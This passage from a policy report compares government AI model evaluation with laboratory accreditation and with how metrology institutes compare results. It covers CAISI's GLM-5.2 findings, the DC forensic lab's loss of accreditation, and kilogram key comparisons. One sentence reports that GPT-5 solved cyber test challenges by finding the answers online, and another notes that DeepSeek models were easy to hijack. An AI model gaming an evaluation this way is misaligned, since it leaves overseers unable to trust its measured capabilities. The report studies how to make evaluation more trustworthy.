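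CAISI also seems to have narrowed what it publishes about Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August about reports that CAISI had dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship. He asked for the justification by 1 September. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to research both subjects and publish "as appropriate", but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on either.

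The centre's independence looks weaker than it did in the spring. Officials dismissed one director within days in April, and the next resigned in July. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On a page of the same name, NIST gives the centre the job of leading "unclassified evaluations", which suggests that other agencies will lead the classified ones.

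### What outsiders could check and dispute

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a reader can check when an evaluator publishes its work. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download them and repeat the public tests. CAISI gave a score and a margin of error for nearly every result on nine capability benchmarks. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 completed 21.4 ± 0.9 per cent of the possible steps and Mythos Preview completed 57.2 ± 1.1 per cent.

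CAISI also described how it elicited the model's capabilities. It named the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that it ran and disclosed that mathematics scores were 5–10 per cent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. It also reported reproducing the developer's own scores on two public tests, a useful check that its set-up was not lowering the model's performance.

The report also contains a dispute that readers cannot settle. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI replied that the model scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test in which models translate software tools into another programming language. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 ± 4.0. If those margins are standard errors, as in CAISI's charts, the 19-point gap is about three times its standard error (19.0 ÷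 √(4.5² + 4.0²) ≈ 3.2), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, the gap was only about 12 points.

CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. This may well explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but the secrecy also means Z.ai cannot check whether the test is fair. PortBench shows that an evaluator can keep its questions secret and still publish scores, margins and a description of the task.

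CAISI had a similar disagreement with DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that this result was worse than DeepSeek's own technical report suggested.

Critics have also disputed how CAISI presents its findings. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI reported that the company's models lagged behind American ones and were far easier for attackers to hijack. Hartford, who builds AI models, accused NIST in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* of turning open science into "a security scare". Hartford drew on the report's data and stressed that the report contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or stolen data. Repeating the tests would not settle this dispute, because it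 is about emphasis, but Hartford could make the argument only because CAISI had published the report.

CAISI's later work partly addresses these complaints, though not necessarily in response to them. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI printed the developer's claims beside its own results and acknowledged that no publicly available attack had hijacked the model. CAISI has also searched its test transcripts for cheating and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a cyber challenge by finding the solution online.

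Readers can also find inconsistencies in published results. The UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, although CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent shortly before. The difference is nearly three times the margin in the earlier report, and the later report does not explain it. The cause may be harmless, such as a change of settings, but outsiders can ask about it. Only people with clearances would know if two runs of the classified benchmark differed in this way.

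### The September hold on AISI's access

The 17-day interruption to AISI's access in September followed a White House request that US agencies test new models first. The order similarly gives the government a model before other trusted partners receive it, but it does not mention foreign governments. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House was applying it to AISI or making a separate request.

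The delay also matters for checking the American results. AISI is one of very few organisations with both the skill and the access to test the same unreleased models as US agencies. If AISI tested a model independently and got a very different result, the NSA would have good reason to look for a mistake. AISI and CAISI had worked together on Kimi K3 in July, but that was a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights publicly.

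Such comparisons are still possible after a 17-day wait, but the wait cuts into the short time AISI has before a release. A full 30 days could leave it testing some models only after the public has them. The two governments would also have to share their results, which the order does not require. AISI can offer this second opinion only if the White House does not object, even though the agencies whose work AISI's findings might call into question answer to the White House.

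## Laboratory accreditation and the Washington DC forensic laboratory that lost it

Laboratories in older fields have a more dependable source of outside scrutiny than AISI can offer American testers. They apply to an accreditation body, which sends specialists to inspect them repeatedly against ISO/IEC 17025. This is the most obvious model for a government AI evaluator. A government crime laboratory in Washington DC was accredited for more than seven years before losing its accreditation in 2021, so its history is a good test of how well the inspections work.

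### What the standard demands

The current edition of ISO/IEC 17025 dates from 2017. It describes how a laboratory must work for others to trust its results. Because it applies to laboratories of every sort, it contains no methods for specific tasks such as testing water or comparing bullets.

A laboratory must look for anything that might bias its findings, including pressure from its own managers, and remove or reduce the risk. The laboratory and its contractors must keep customers' information confidential. It has to define what each job requires, check that staff can do the work before authorising them, and continue to monitor them. It must also validate any method it develops or alters by showing that the method suits its purpose, for example by trying it on samples whose contents are already known.

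The laboratory must also evaluate its measurement uncertainty. Suppose it finds 9 micrograms of lead in a litre of water, give or take 2, and the legal limit is 10. The water may or may not meet the limit, so the laboratory needs a decision rule, set in advance, for whether such a result is a pass or a fail.

Between inspections, staff check their own results by retesting stored samples, running samples with known answers and taking part in proficiency tests where these exist. Their records must let someone else repeat the work. An AI evaluator would need to keep a record of the model version, prompts, settings and transcripts. When something goes wrong, the laboratory must find the cause, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere and confirm that its correction worked.

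### From application to yearly visits

Accreditation procedures are similar in most countries, and the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026) describes one in detail. A laboratory names the tests it wants accredited and sends documents on its staff, equipment, methods and management. Its management system must have been running for at least two months before the main assessment, so assessors have some records to inspect. If the laboratory asks, the Council makes a preliminary visit to point out problems.

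For the main assessment, the Council sends a team leader and technical assessors drawn from government departments, universities and other laboratories. They interview staff and can ask them to demonstrate tests, analyse samples that the Council supplies or join a comparison with other laboratories. The assessors grade each fault as minor, significant or critical. A critical fault, such as a gross lack of competence or serious doubt about the laboratory's integrity, rules out accreditation for the test concerned. For lesser faults, the laboratory has a month to submit a correction, with evidence and an analysis of the cause.

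A committee then reviews the assessors' report and decides whether to accredit the laboratory. A successful laboratory receives a four-year certificate and a schedule of the specific tests it covers. The Council stresses that accreditation is "not a blanket approval" of everything the laboratory does. ANAB (2020), the US accreditation body that assessed the Washington laboratory, listed the laboratory's scope by discipline, item and equipment. The entry for checking whether a gun works, for example, listed measuring equipment and visual inspection.

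After granting accreditation, the Council normally inspects the laboratory once a year and can arrive unannounced if it receives a complaint. The laboratory pays an annual fee and assessment charges, so an accreditor has some financial reason to keep its customers satisfied.

### Checking the accreditor

Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which covers their impartiality, their assessors' competence and their rules for suspending or withdrawing accreditation. Experts from other accreditation bodies check that each body follows it. IAAC's *International recognition*, a guide from the accreditation group for the Americas, explains that a body must generally pass an evaluation within a regional group and then undergo another every four years. Members that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, under which an accredited result from one country should be acceptable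 in another.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has run the worldwide arrangement since 1 January 2026. It replaced the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt mainly with certification. The two organisations agreed in 2019 to create a single successor, according to Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). Global ACI launched its own recognition arrangement on the day it took over, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), and *Global ACI*, a page from BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, gives the same date for the handover.

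Peer evaluators examine how an accreditor works but do not recheck the results of every laboratory it has approved. ANAB could therefore have passed its peer evaluation while a laboratory it had accredited was matching bullets to the wrong guns.

### The disputed cartridge cases

The District of Columbia created its Department of Forensic Sciences under a 2011 law, partly to take forensic work out of the police chain of command. The laboratory opened in October 2012. Wegel's *Report on Conformance*, the lead assessor's account, records that a team of five assessors and experts spent three days there in September 2013. They inspected the building, read procedures and records, and interviewed staff. The laboratory received accreditation that October.

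The laboratory lost its accreditation as a result of a murder prosecution, *United States v. McLeod*. Examiners in its firearms unit compared cartridge cases, the metal shells that hold a bullet's powder, from two killings in 2015 and concluded that the same gun had fired them. Independent examiners working for the US Attorney's Office, the federal prosecutors in Washington, concluded that the cases came from different guns.

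A gun's breech face, the surface behind the cartridge, leaves an impression on the shell when the gun fires. Some features of the impression come from the gun's design, and others from tiny flaws in that particular weapon. If the design features on two shells clearly differ, the examiner should conclude that different guns fired them. SNA International's *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021), a review that the city commissioned after the collapse, found a clear difference in design features and agreed with the prosecutors' examiners. It said the mistake was large enough to raise doubts about the competence of the staff who had made it.

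The laboratory's own staff had also disagreed. SNA International counted five who thought the shells matched and two who thought they did not. Managers then settled on "inconclusive", partly as a compromise. But examiners are supposed to use that word when the marks have too little detail to decide, and these marks had enough.

The managers left the two dissenting opinions out of their otherwise detailed accounts to ANAB and to the laboratory's scientific advisory board. Prosecutors learned of the opinions only after issuing a subpoena and obtaining a judge's order, according to *SNA Report Review* (Budowle, Carroll and Weller, 2022). These three outside experts had audited the firearms unit for the US Attorney's Office and the city's Attorney General. They disagreed with SNA International that the "inconclusive" verdict was a technical error, because they had evidence that managers chose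 it without further examination of the shells. I find their reading more convincing, since misunderstanding the word would not explain why the managers kept quiet about the dissent.

### Why ANAB missed it

ANAB had good reason to look closely at the laboratory before the collapse, because a prosecutor had complained to it about the McLeod case on 16 June 2020 and asked it to keep the complaint confidential. The following month, assessors visited the firearms unit with the complaint and specific directions to investigate. They found few faults, and the laboratory corrected them. ANAB renewed the accreditation on 1 October and closed the complaint the next day. This account comes from ANAB's own vice president for forensics, as recorded in the DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *Science Advisory Board WebEx Meeting Minutes* (2021).

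The three auditors had much worse access. The laboratory refused to cooperate, so they could not watch work, interview current staff or read files on site, as the Attorney General explained in a letter to the city's inspector general (Racine, 2021, *Final Report of Review and Audit of Selected Casework*). They relied on case documents, interviews with former employees and the inspector general's interviews. Even so, they reported in March 2021 that they had no confidence in the firearms unit's results and recommended that the unit stop work immediately.

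Skill is unlikely to explain the difference, because one of the auditors was a certified ANAB assessor. The auditors could draw on people who no longer worked for the laboratory's managers, records that a court had ordered disclosed, and evidence that other experts had re-examined. ANAB relied more on what the laboratory chose to show it.

Re-examining evidence might have exposed the laboratory's errors without a whistle-blower or subpoena. By November 2020, the auditors had covered 60 cases and found discrepancies in 12, including six in which they reached a different conclusion about the evidence, according to WTOP's *DC forensic lab under scrutiny after evidence errors discovered in murder cases* (2020). If one case in ten had a wrong conclusion, an assessor who had 20 randomly chosen cases re-examined would have had about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).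 The auditors' cases may not have been a random sample, so the true error rate could have been lower, but re-examining 20 cases would still have cost little compared with what followed.

Reading the McLeod file would have been much less useful. The firearms unit used a shortened procedure to confirm leads from a national ballistics database, with no worksheets or overall photographs of each shell. The file also contained a mislabelled photograph from an unrelated case. SNA International found more generally that the laboratory's documents appeared compliant "on the surface".

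The deception does not excuse everything the assessors overlooked. SNA International listed 33 areas where the laboratory failed to meet the accreditation requirements, ten of them in its digital evidence unit. That unit had no validated basis for its technical procedures and no records showing that staff had completed the required training and competency tests. ANAB had accredited the unit in 2018. An accreditation visit should find missing validation and training records, and assessors can ask for these records without a subpoena. The unit may have deteriorated after 2018, but ANAB made surveillance checks on the laboratory in 2019 and 2020.

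Proficiency tests also failed to reveal the fingerprint unit's problems. Every examiner passed the tests taken between March 2019 and October 2021, yet SNA International referred to 42 cases that the unit had evaluated improperly. In one, staff judged only two of nine prints clear enough to use. An outside examiner found eight usable and matched seven of them to one person. The tests showed that examiners could match prints, but the examiners' main weakness was in deciding which prints to try. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake if they are tested on scoring when the hard part is elicitation.

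The laboratory had received two earlier warnings. In 2012 an outside firm tested 11 fingerprint examiners who were due to transfer from the police, and only two passed. SNA International found no sign that the laboratory had acted on the results. In 2014 an expert working for prosecutors questioned how the biology unit interpreted mixtures of several people's DNA. ANAB investigated, found eight major faults and one minor one, and suspended that unit from April 2015 to February 2016. The laboratory corrected the unit's faults but did not examine whether its management had caused them or whether other units had similar problems.

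A customer with its own expert exposed the errors both times. City Attorney General Karl Racine told the council that ANAB's process would not have uncovered the misconduct because "it is not designed to" (Racine, 2021, *Statement of Karl A. Racine, Attorney General for the District of Columbia*). He seems right about concealment but too generous to ANAB about missing records. Racine also complained that the laboratory's leaders had repeatedly cited their accreditation as evidence that nothing was wrong, so accreditation had made a failing laboratory harder to challenge.

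Prosecutors had a stake in these disputes. The laboratory portrayed the McLeod complaint as an attempt to influence its results. Washington City Paper reported that the prosecutor who took the complaint to ANAB had hoped to use the laboratory's firearms findings in another murder trial. But SNA International reviewed the McLeod evidence for the city and reached the same conclusion as the prosecutors' examiners, so the prosecutors' stake does not explain that conclusion.

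The advisory board should have been a more neutral check. The law required the laboratory to have one, with nine voting members, all outside scientists. Board members asked several times for case files, but the laboratory refused. One person SNA International interviewed called the board a "paper tiger". A government could easily make the same mistake with an AI evaluator by appointing distinguished advisers and showing them only slides instead of test records.

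### Suspension and the damage to court cases

Once it had the audit report, ANAB suspended the entire forensic laboratory on 2 April 2021, 15 days after the auditors finished. *Immediate Suspension of the Department of Forensic Sciences' ANAB Accreditation* (Sale, 2021) cited credible evidence that the laboratory had "deliberately concealed information from the ANAB assessment team". ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditor to begin withdrawing accreditation when a laboratory intentionally hides information. Withdrawal took effect 30 days later and covered DNA, drugs, fingerprints and digital evidence as well as firearms.

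Shortly before the suspension, the laboratory's internal inquiry into the McLeod complaint recommended no further action, according to the DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *Addendum Report of Complaint Inquiry Review*.

The effects extended beyond gun cases. The laboratory stopped all forensic casework and sent evidence to outside laboratories. The US Attorney, Matthew Graves, said in 2023 that many of the cases his office could not pursue involved drugs that the laboratory was no longer accredited to test (WTOP's *DC crime lab appears to regain partial accreditation*, 2023). Prosecutors said they were ready to re-examine hundreds of open cases and past convictions (WTOP's *Probe of DC crime lab could ‘blow up’ criminal justice system*, 2021). In the McLeod case, a judge called the laboratory's conduct "shameful" in June 2022 but allowed the prosecution to continue, according to a headline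 collected by Forensic Resources.

Washington City Paper's *Failing the Test* reported that the city had not carried out the retesting it had promised as part of the review of old convictions, and that public defenders had begun their own review of affected cases. Withdrawing accreditation protects people who would have relied on a laboratory's future results, but it does not by itself help those who relied on earlier ones, and an accreditor cannot reopen a conviction. If a state AI evaluator lost its accreditation, somebody would likewise have to decide which of its past reports needed checking, including reports on models already in public use.

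### Regaining accreditation

The two sets of reviewers disagreed about how the laboratory should regain accreditation. SNA International thought the biology and chemistry units could make their corrections within weeks and apply on their own. Budowle and colleagues wanted every unit to wait until the laboratory had new leadership and a quality manager with authority to stop work. They pointed out that the biology unit had left awkward data out of its account of validating its DNA software.

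In the end, it took two years. ANAB issued a new *Certificate of Accreditation* (2023) on 22 December 2023, covering the biology and chemistry units and valid until April 2028. The laboratory's director said the assessors had found nothing that needed correcting, according to WTOP's *Cleared to process some evidence again, DC crime lab faces big backlog* (2024). That is a good result, but the units had done no casework for more than two and a half years. Assessors could check whether staff knew how to do the tests, but they had no recent disputes with prosecutors to help them judge how managers would behave under pressure.

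The fingerprint unit regained accreditation on 17 January 2025. The laboratory dissolved its firearms unit in 2021 and does not expect to finish rebuilding it until the end of 2028, according to the DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *FY 2025 Performance Accountability Report* (2026). The laboratory estimates that the unit needs six analysts, a manager and a technical leader. But in May, Diaz told the city council that the proposed 2027 budget contained no new posts (*FY26-27 Budget Question Responses*, 2026).

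The same performance report shows that the reaccredited laboratory still has trouble meeting its own quality targets. In the 2025 financial year, it completed only 24 per cent of its analyses of what caused a fault within 30 working days, against a target of 100 per cent. The laboratory attributes this to more thorough investigation, including interviews with the people involved. The slower analyses may well be an improvement, given how its earlier inquiries ended.

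### Pass, fail and inconclusive in cybersecurity testing

Cybersecurity testing is closer to the work of AISI and CAISI than crime-scene analysis is, and accreditors already apply ISO/IEC 17025 to it, though the standard fits awkwardly. Many results are verdicts of pass, fail or inconclusive, which depend on expert judgement and don't come with a margin of error. The tools also change constantly, and a new version of a scanner may find flaws that the previous one missed.

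*A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) examines these problems at an accredited laboratory in Tunisia that tests connected products. An outside assessor had found that customers were in effect declaring their own compliance through checklists, which is not equivalent to a laboratory's finding. The assessor also noticed that the laboratory's procedure for checking its results called for a numerical comparison score, a standard tool of measurement science that did not suit its pass-or-fail verdicts.

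The researchers' main remedy was to write explicit decision rules stating what evidence is enough for each verdict and who may approve it. They also linked each verdict to its evidence and recorded tool versions. When they tried this on a security assessment with 41 applicable requirements, their index of ambiguous verdicts fell from 0.976 to 0.049, which is consistent with a drop from 40 ambiguous verdicts to two. Thirty-seven inconclusive verdicts became passes.

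That improvement is hard to interpret. The new rules may have helped reviewers recognise evidence that was already sufficient, or they may just have made it easier to pass. Nobody independently established which products' features were secure, and the researchers caution that one laboratory's experience does not show the method will work elsewhere. The Washington case is a reason to be wary of any procedure that turns disagreement or doubt into a definite verdict. A more convincing trial would give the same evidence to a second laboratory, or plant known flaws in a product and count how many pass review under the new rules.

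AI evaluators would face the same difficulty in deciding whether a model "can" carry out an attack. They could set a decision rule before testing, such as three successes in ten attempts, and publish it with the result. This would make the verdict repeatable, but it would not show that three in ten is the right threshold for concern.

### Flexible scope

Accreditation usually has a fixed scope, and a laboratory must apply to add a test or method. In Singapore, a laboratory that wants an extension considered at a scheduled assessment must send the supporting documents at least a month beforehand. An AI evaluator might receive a new model, build software to run it and have to report before the accreditor has read the application.

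A flexible scope deals with this by letting the laboratory make some decisions itself. The accreditor approves a bounded field of work and the laboratory's procedure for developing and validating methods within it. Staff can then update a tool or add a closely related test without asking the accreditor first. They must validate the change, confirm who is competent to use it, and keep an up-to-date list of the methods they offer. At the next visit, the assessors check a sample of the changes to see whether the laboratory followed its procedure.

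For an AI evaluator, the field might be tests of whether AI agents can break into simulated networks. New prompts or a new set of challenges would fall within it, but tests of biological knowledge would need a new assessment. Validating each new challenge might have caught some of the faulty prompts in AISI's July tests. It would not have dealt with the open internet access, because ISO/IEC 17025 mainly covers whether results are valid and barely addresses harm that a test might do to strangers.

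Flexible scope also depends heavily on the laboratory's internal quality staff, who approve changes that an outside assessor may not see for a year. Budowle and colleagues found that the quality unit at the Washington laboratory apparently lacked the authority to make improvements. An accreditor could reasonably start a new AI evaluator on a fixed scope and extend it only after seeing the quality manager reject or halt work that senior managers wanted to release.

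## How national measurement institutes compare results and review one another

An accreditor can usually check an ordinary laboratory's results against those of a better laboratory. A firm that calibrates weights, for example, sends its best weight to the national measurement institute and learns how far its own value is from the institute's. The national institute has no higher laboratory to check its results against. If NIST's kilogram were slightly too heavy, every American weight calibrated from it would have the same error, and comparing those weights with each other would not reveal it. AISI and CAISI are in a similar position because no higher testing body exists to check their results.

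National measurement institutes measure the same things, publish how far apart their results are, and review each other's work. They have done this under a common set of rules since 1999.

### The mutual recognition arrangement

The rules come from the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises BIPM, the international bureau near Paris. Directors of 38 national institutes signed its mutual recognition arrangement (CIPM MRA) in October 1999. BIPM (2015) attributed the arrangement partly to regulators who, as trade became global, still wanted measurements traceable to their own national institute. Another cause was the growth of accreditation, which required ordinary laboratories to show that they could measure competently. An accreditor's certificate is unreliable if the national standard behind the laboratory's measurements is wrong.

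CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) is a technical agreement between the directors of national measurement institutes, who sign with their governments' approval. It is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations. Each institute remains wholly responsible for its own results.

The evidence comes mainly from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same or similar items. Expert committees choose measurements that test the main techniques in a field. The most capable institutes take part in a worldwide round, and regional organisations then run their own rounds for other members. A few institutes join both, so organisers can link the two sets of results without sending one object to every country.

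Each institute also declares its calibration and measurement capabilities, meaning what it can measure for customers, over what range and with what uncertainty. According to BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023), specialists from the institute's own region review these claims first, and then specialists from other regions review them. BIPM publishes a claim in an open database only after all the reviewing regions have approved it. The database also contains the comparison results, with the institutes' names.

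The institute needs a quality system that meets ISO/IEC 17025, the same standard that accreditors apply to ordinary laboratories. Its regional organisation must review the whole system at least every five years. The organisation can bring in an accreditation body or do the review itself. It may also choose peers to visit the institute and examine its procedures. BIPM says these visits may be needed but does not require one for every review.

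According to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*, in November 2026 the database covered 262 participating institutes and organisations, 1,290 key comparisons, 786 supplementary comparisons for more specific needs, and 26,448 capability claims. BIPM reported that at the end of 2025 the institutes came from 64 member states and 36 associates, and that four international organisations had also signed.

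Those figures work out at about 13 claims for every comparison, so reviewers must often judge a claim from results on a related measurement. This is deliberate, because testing every claim would take far more work, but it makes the reviewers' judgement important. An institute that does badly in a comparison is primarily responsible for bringing its published claims into line with the result, and the regional organisation is supposed to check whether it does.

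### Reference values, consistency and E_n

In a key comparison, each institute reports a value xᵢ and a standard uncertainty uᵢ, which is roughly the size of error it expects. The organisers usually take a weighted mean as the reference value, giving more weight to institutes that claim smaller uncertainties:

x_ref = Σ(xᵢ/uᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/uᵢ²), with standard uncertainty u_ref = 1/√Σ(1/uᵢ²)

They then check whether the results scatter more than the stated uncertainties can explain. The usual test is chi-squared:

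χ² = Σ(xᵢ − x_ref)²/uᵢ²

If the uncertainties are realistic, χ² should be close to the number of institutes minus one. The organisers compare χ² with a limit that consistent results would exceed only 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose institutes A, B and C weigh the same object and report deviations from its nominal mass of 10, 14 and 30 micrograms, with standard uncertainties of 4, 4 and 5. Weighting each result by the inverse square of its uncertainty (1/16, 1/16 and 1/25) gives a mean of 16.4 micrograms with a standard uncertainty of 2.5. Chi-squared is 2.53 + 0.35 + 7.44 = 10.32, which exceeds the limit of 5.99 for three institutes, so the results are inconsistent.

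According to *A Bayesian approach to the linking of key comparisons* (2015), such a result means that either the statistical model is wrong or the data are suspect. The result does not show where the error lies. C contributes most of the total, but A and B may have made the same mistake.

An institute's own result is its degree of equivalence, which consists of its deviation from the reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation:

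dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref, with expanded uncertainty U(dᵢ) = 2√(uᵢ² − u_ref²)

The factor of 2 gives a range with about 95 per cent confidence. The sign is minus because the institute's own result helped to set the reference value, pulling that value closer to the result. For an institute whose result did not go into the mean, the sign is plus. In the example, C's deviation is 13.6 micrograms with an expanded uncertainty of 8.7, so C disagrees with the reference value by more than can be explained by the uncertainties.

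Organisers of proficiency tests often express such a comparison as a single score:

E_n = (x_lab − x_ref)/√(U_lab² + U_ref²)

U_lab is the laboratory's expanded uncertainty, and U_ref is that of a reference value obtained independently of the laboratory. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. The mean of A and B alone is 12 micrograms, with an expanded uncertainty of 5.7. C differs from that mean by 18 and has an expanded uncertainty of 10. The combined uncertainty is √(10² + 5.7²), or about 11.5, so C fails with an E_n of 1.57. Dividing C's earlier deviation of 13.6 by 8.7 also gives 1.57, so leaving C out of the mean does not change the result as long as each case uses the right uncertainty formula.

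A competent laboratory will fall outside the limit about once in 20 attempts by chance. In a comparison with ten independent results, the chance that at least one falls outside is roughly 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A single narrow failure is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but repeated failures in the same direction are much stronger evidence.

A laboratory can also pass by claiming a larger uncertainty. If C had stated a standard uncertainty of 10 micrograms instead of 5, its E_n against A and B would have been 0.87. The public capability claims discourage this, because C would have to offer its customers the larger uncertainty too. The deterrent is weaker when an institute has no customers who care about the difference.

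Repeating the weighing might not help C, because if its balance is misaligned, a hundred weighings will agree closely and all be wrong. *Degrees of Equivalence in a Key Comparison* (2010) compared three statistical models of key comparison results and supported one in which each laboratory has its own systematic error.

### The kilogram after 2019

Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype of the Kilogram, a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris. Institutes compared their standards with it, directly or through BIPM's copies. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, so in principle any institute with the right equipment can produce its own kilogram without comparing it with anyone else's standard.

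Two methods are accurate enough to establish the kilogram from the Planck constant. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that physicists can relate to that constant. China's institute uses a variant, the joule balance. The X-ray crystal density method works out how many atoms a sphere of very pure silicon contains, and from that its mass. The two methods share little physics, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

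The experiments did not agree well enough. Eight measurements of the Planck constant went into the new definition of the kilogram in 2017, and some differed by as much as four standard uncertainties (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). If each institute had started to issue its own kilogram, two of them could have certified contradictory values for the same weight.

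In 2017, the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), the CIPM's expert committee on mass, therefore asked institutes to calibrate weights from an agreed "consensus value", rather than directly from their own realisations, until the experiments matched within their uncertainties. A series of key comparisons would supply the data.

*Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the round that began in 2024. Each institute calibrated one or two of its own 1 kg weights with its own experiment and sent them to BIPM. To take part, it needed a standard uncertainty below 200 micrograms and a peer-reviewed paper detailing the sources of that uncertainty. BIPM weighed the weights against each other in vacuum, or in air if the institute had used air, and made 468 pairwise comparisons. The institutes checked their weights before and after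 the journey, and 15 of the 18 had changed by no more than 10 micrograms.

The earlier rounds, in 2019 and 2021, followed the same scheme, and BIPM reported the results of both. In each round, the most precise experiments included a Kibble balance at Canada's National Research Council (NRC) and silicon spheres at Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB).

| Comparison | Participants | Reference value relative to BIPM's working standards (µg) | Gap between NRC and PTB (µg) | Chi-squared and its limit |
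|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | −18.8 ± 7.5 | 37 ± 17 | 7.8 (12.6) |
| 2021 | 9 | −15.2 ± 7.4 | 50 ± 18 | 8.9 (15.5) |
| 2024 | 10 | −10.7 ± 6.4 | 28 ± 18 | 5.5 (16.9) |

*The ± figures are standard uncertainties.*

All three rounds passed the chi-squared test, which makes the results look better than they were. In 2021, NRC and PTB differed by nearly three times their combined uncertainty. A chi-squared test on those two results alone would have given about 7.7, above the limit of 3.84. The two results also made up 71 per cent of the weight in the reference value, a dominance that BIPM called "problematic".

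The group passed because the other seven institutes agreed closely. Calculated from their published deviations, their contribution to the total of 8.9 was only about 1.2, when institutes with realistic uncertainties would normally contribute about seven. They had probably been cautious and claimed larger uncertainties than they needed. This is a minor fault in a single laboratory, but when most of a group does it, the total can stay under the limit even if two other institutes seriously disagree.

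The individual scores were more informative. Dividing each absolute deviation by its expanded uncertainty gives about 1.14 for NRC and 1.28 for PTB in 2021, both above the usual limit of 1. A similar gap had appeared in the 2017 data and the 2019 round, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

### PTB's error and the consensus value

A mistake at PTB was part of the cause. A silicon sphere has a thin surface layer, mostly oxide, whose mass the institute must add to that of the crystal. When PTB investigated the X-ray equipment it used to calibrate its reference samples for this measurement, it found that its software sometimes handled the background signal badly and underestimated the amount of oxygen. With a better model, the surface layers on its two spheres came out about 14 micrograms heavier, and a related correction added another microgram. Stock and colleagues reported that a similar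 error had affected PTB's 2019 and 2021 results.

The gap with NRC shrank by 22 micrograms between 2021 and 2024, and the correction could explain about 15 of them. NRC is still slightly outside the limit, at about 1.02. BIPM and PTB also get different results for the mass difference between PTB's two travelling weights. The discrepancy was 24 micrograms in 2019 and has been between 11 and 15 since. PTB looked for the cause in 2023 and 2024 without reaching a clear conclusion.

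The comparisons worked as a good check should in this case, though slowly. They repeatedly showed two excellent laboratories that at least one of them was wrong, but they could not find the faulty software. Only PTB had the equipment, raw data and detailed knowledge to do that.

CCM (2019) had set out how to calculate the consensus value while such disagreements lasted. The first value was the unweighted average of the old prototype's value, a 2016 pilot study and the reference value from the 2019 comparison. Later values are the unweighted average of the three most recent sets of data, which stops one very precise round from dominating. The committee can also limit each change to 5 micrograms to protect users from sudden jumps.

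The committee applied the limit in its latest revision. The three comparisons averaged 14.9 micrograms below the value maintained by BIPM's working standards, 7.9 lower than the previous consensus. The committee lowered the consensus by only 5 micrograms, to 12 below, and the new value took effect on 1 March 2026. Stock and Davidson did not correct the 2019 and 2021 reference values in that average for PTB's mistake. If PTB was 15 micrograms too low in both rounds, the corrected average would have been about 12 micrograms below, so the limit seems to have brought the committee close to the better answer by luck.

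The three-round average had a standard uncertainty of 4.7 micrograms, but the CCM kept the uncertainty at 20 micrograms, which is typical of a mature experiment. It had adopted the consensus value to deal with disagreement and did not want to use averaging to make the kilogram look more certain. That was wise, because averaging does not reduce errors that the experiments have in common.

Before institutes can return to their own realisations, at least five experiments must agree with the reference value in two consecutive comparisons, with standard uncertainties of 40 micrograms or less. At least three of those experiments need uncertainties of 20 micrograms or less. The group must include both physical methods, and the consensus value must be within 5 micrograms of the latest reference value.

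The 2024 results come close to meeting the conditions set in 2019. NRC, NIST and PTB all had uncertainties below 20 micrograms, and Japan's institute just missed at 21. But if agreement means a score no larger than 1, NRC narrowly failed in both of the last two rounds and PTB failed in 2021. The institutes will probably need at least one more comparison. Setting the conditions before anyone knew the results made it harder for institutes to declare success out of impatience.

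### Time and cost

Comparisons take a long time even when the measurements are well understood. For the 2024 round, PTB measured the volumes of its spheres in mid-2023. The institutes calibrated most of the travelling weights between September 2024 and February 2025, and BIPM weighed them in March and April. The final report is dated 8 December 2025, and the new consensus value took effect almost three months later. The 2019 round was faster, taking just under a year from the technical protocol to the final report, according to the timetable in *First CCM key comparison of kg realizations* (Stock, 2021).

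A kilogram weight changes little in a year, but an AI model may be replaced in that time. The CCM also planned to compare kilograms every two years, but changed the interval to three in 2023 to limit the burden.

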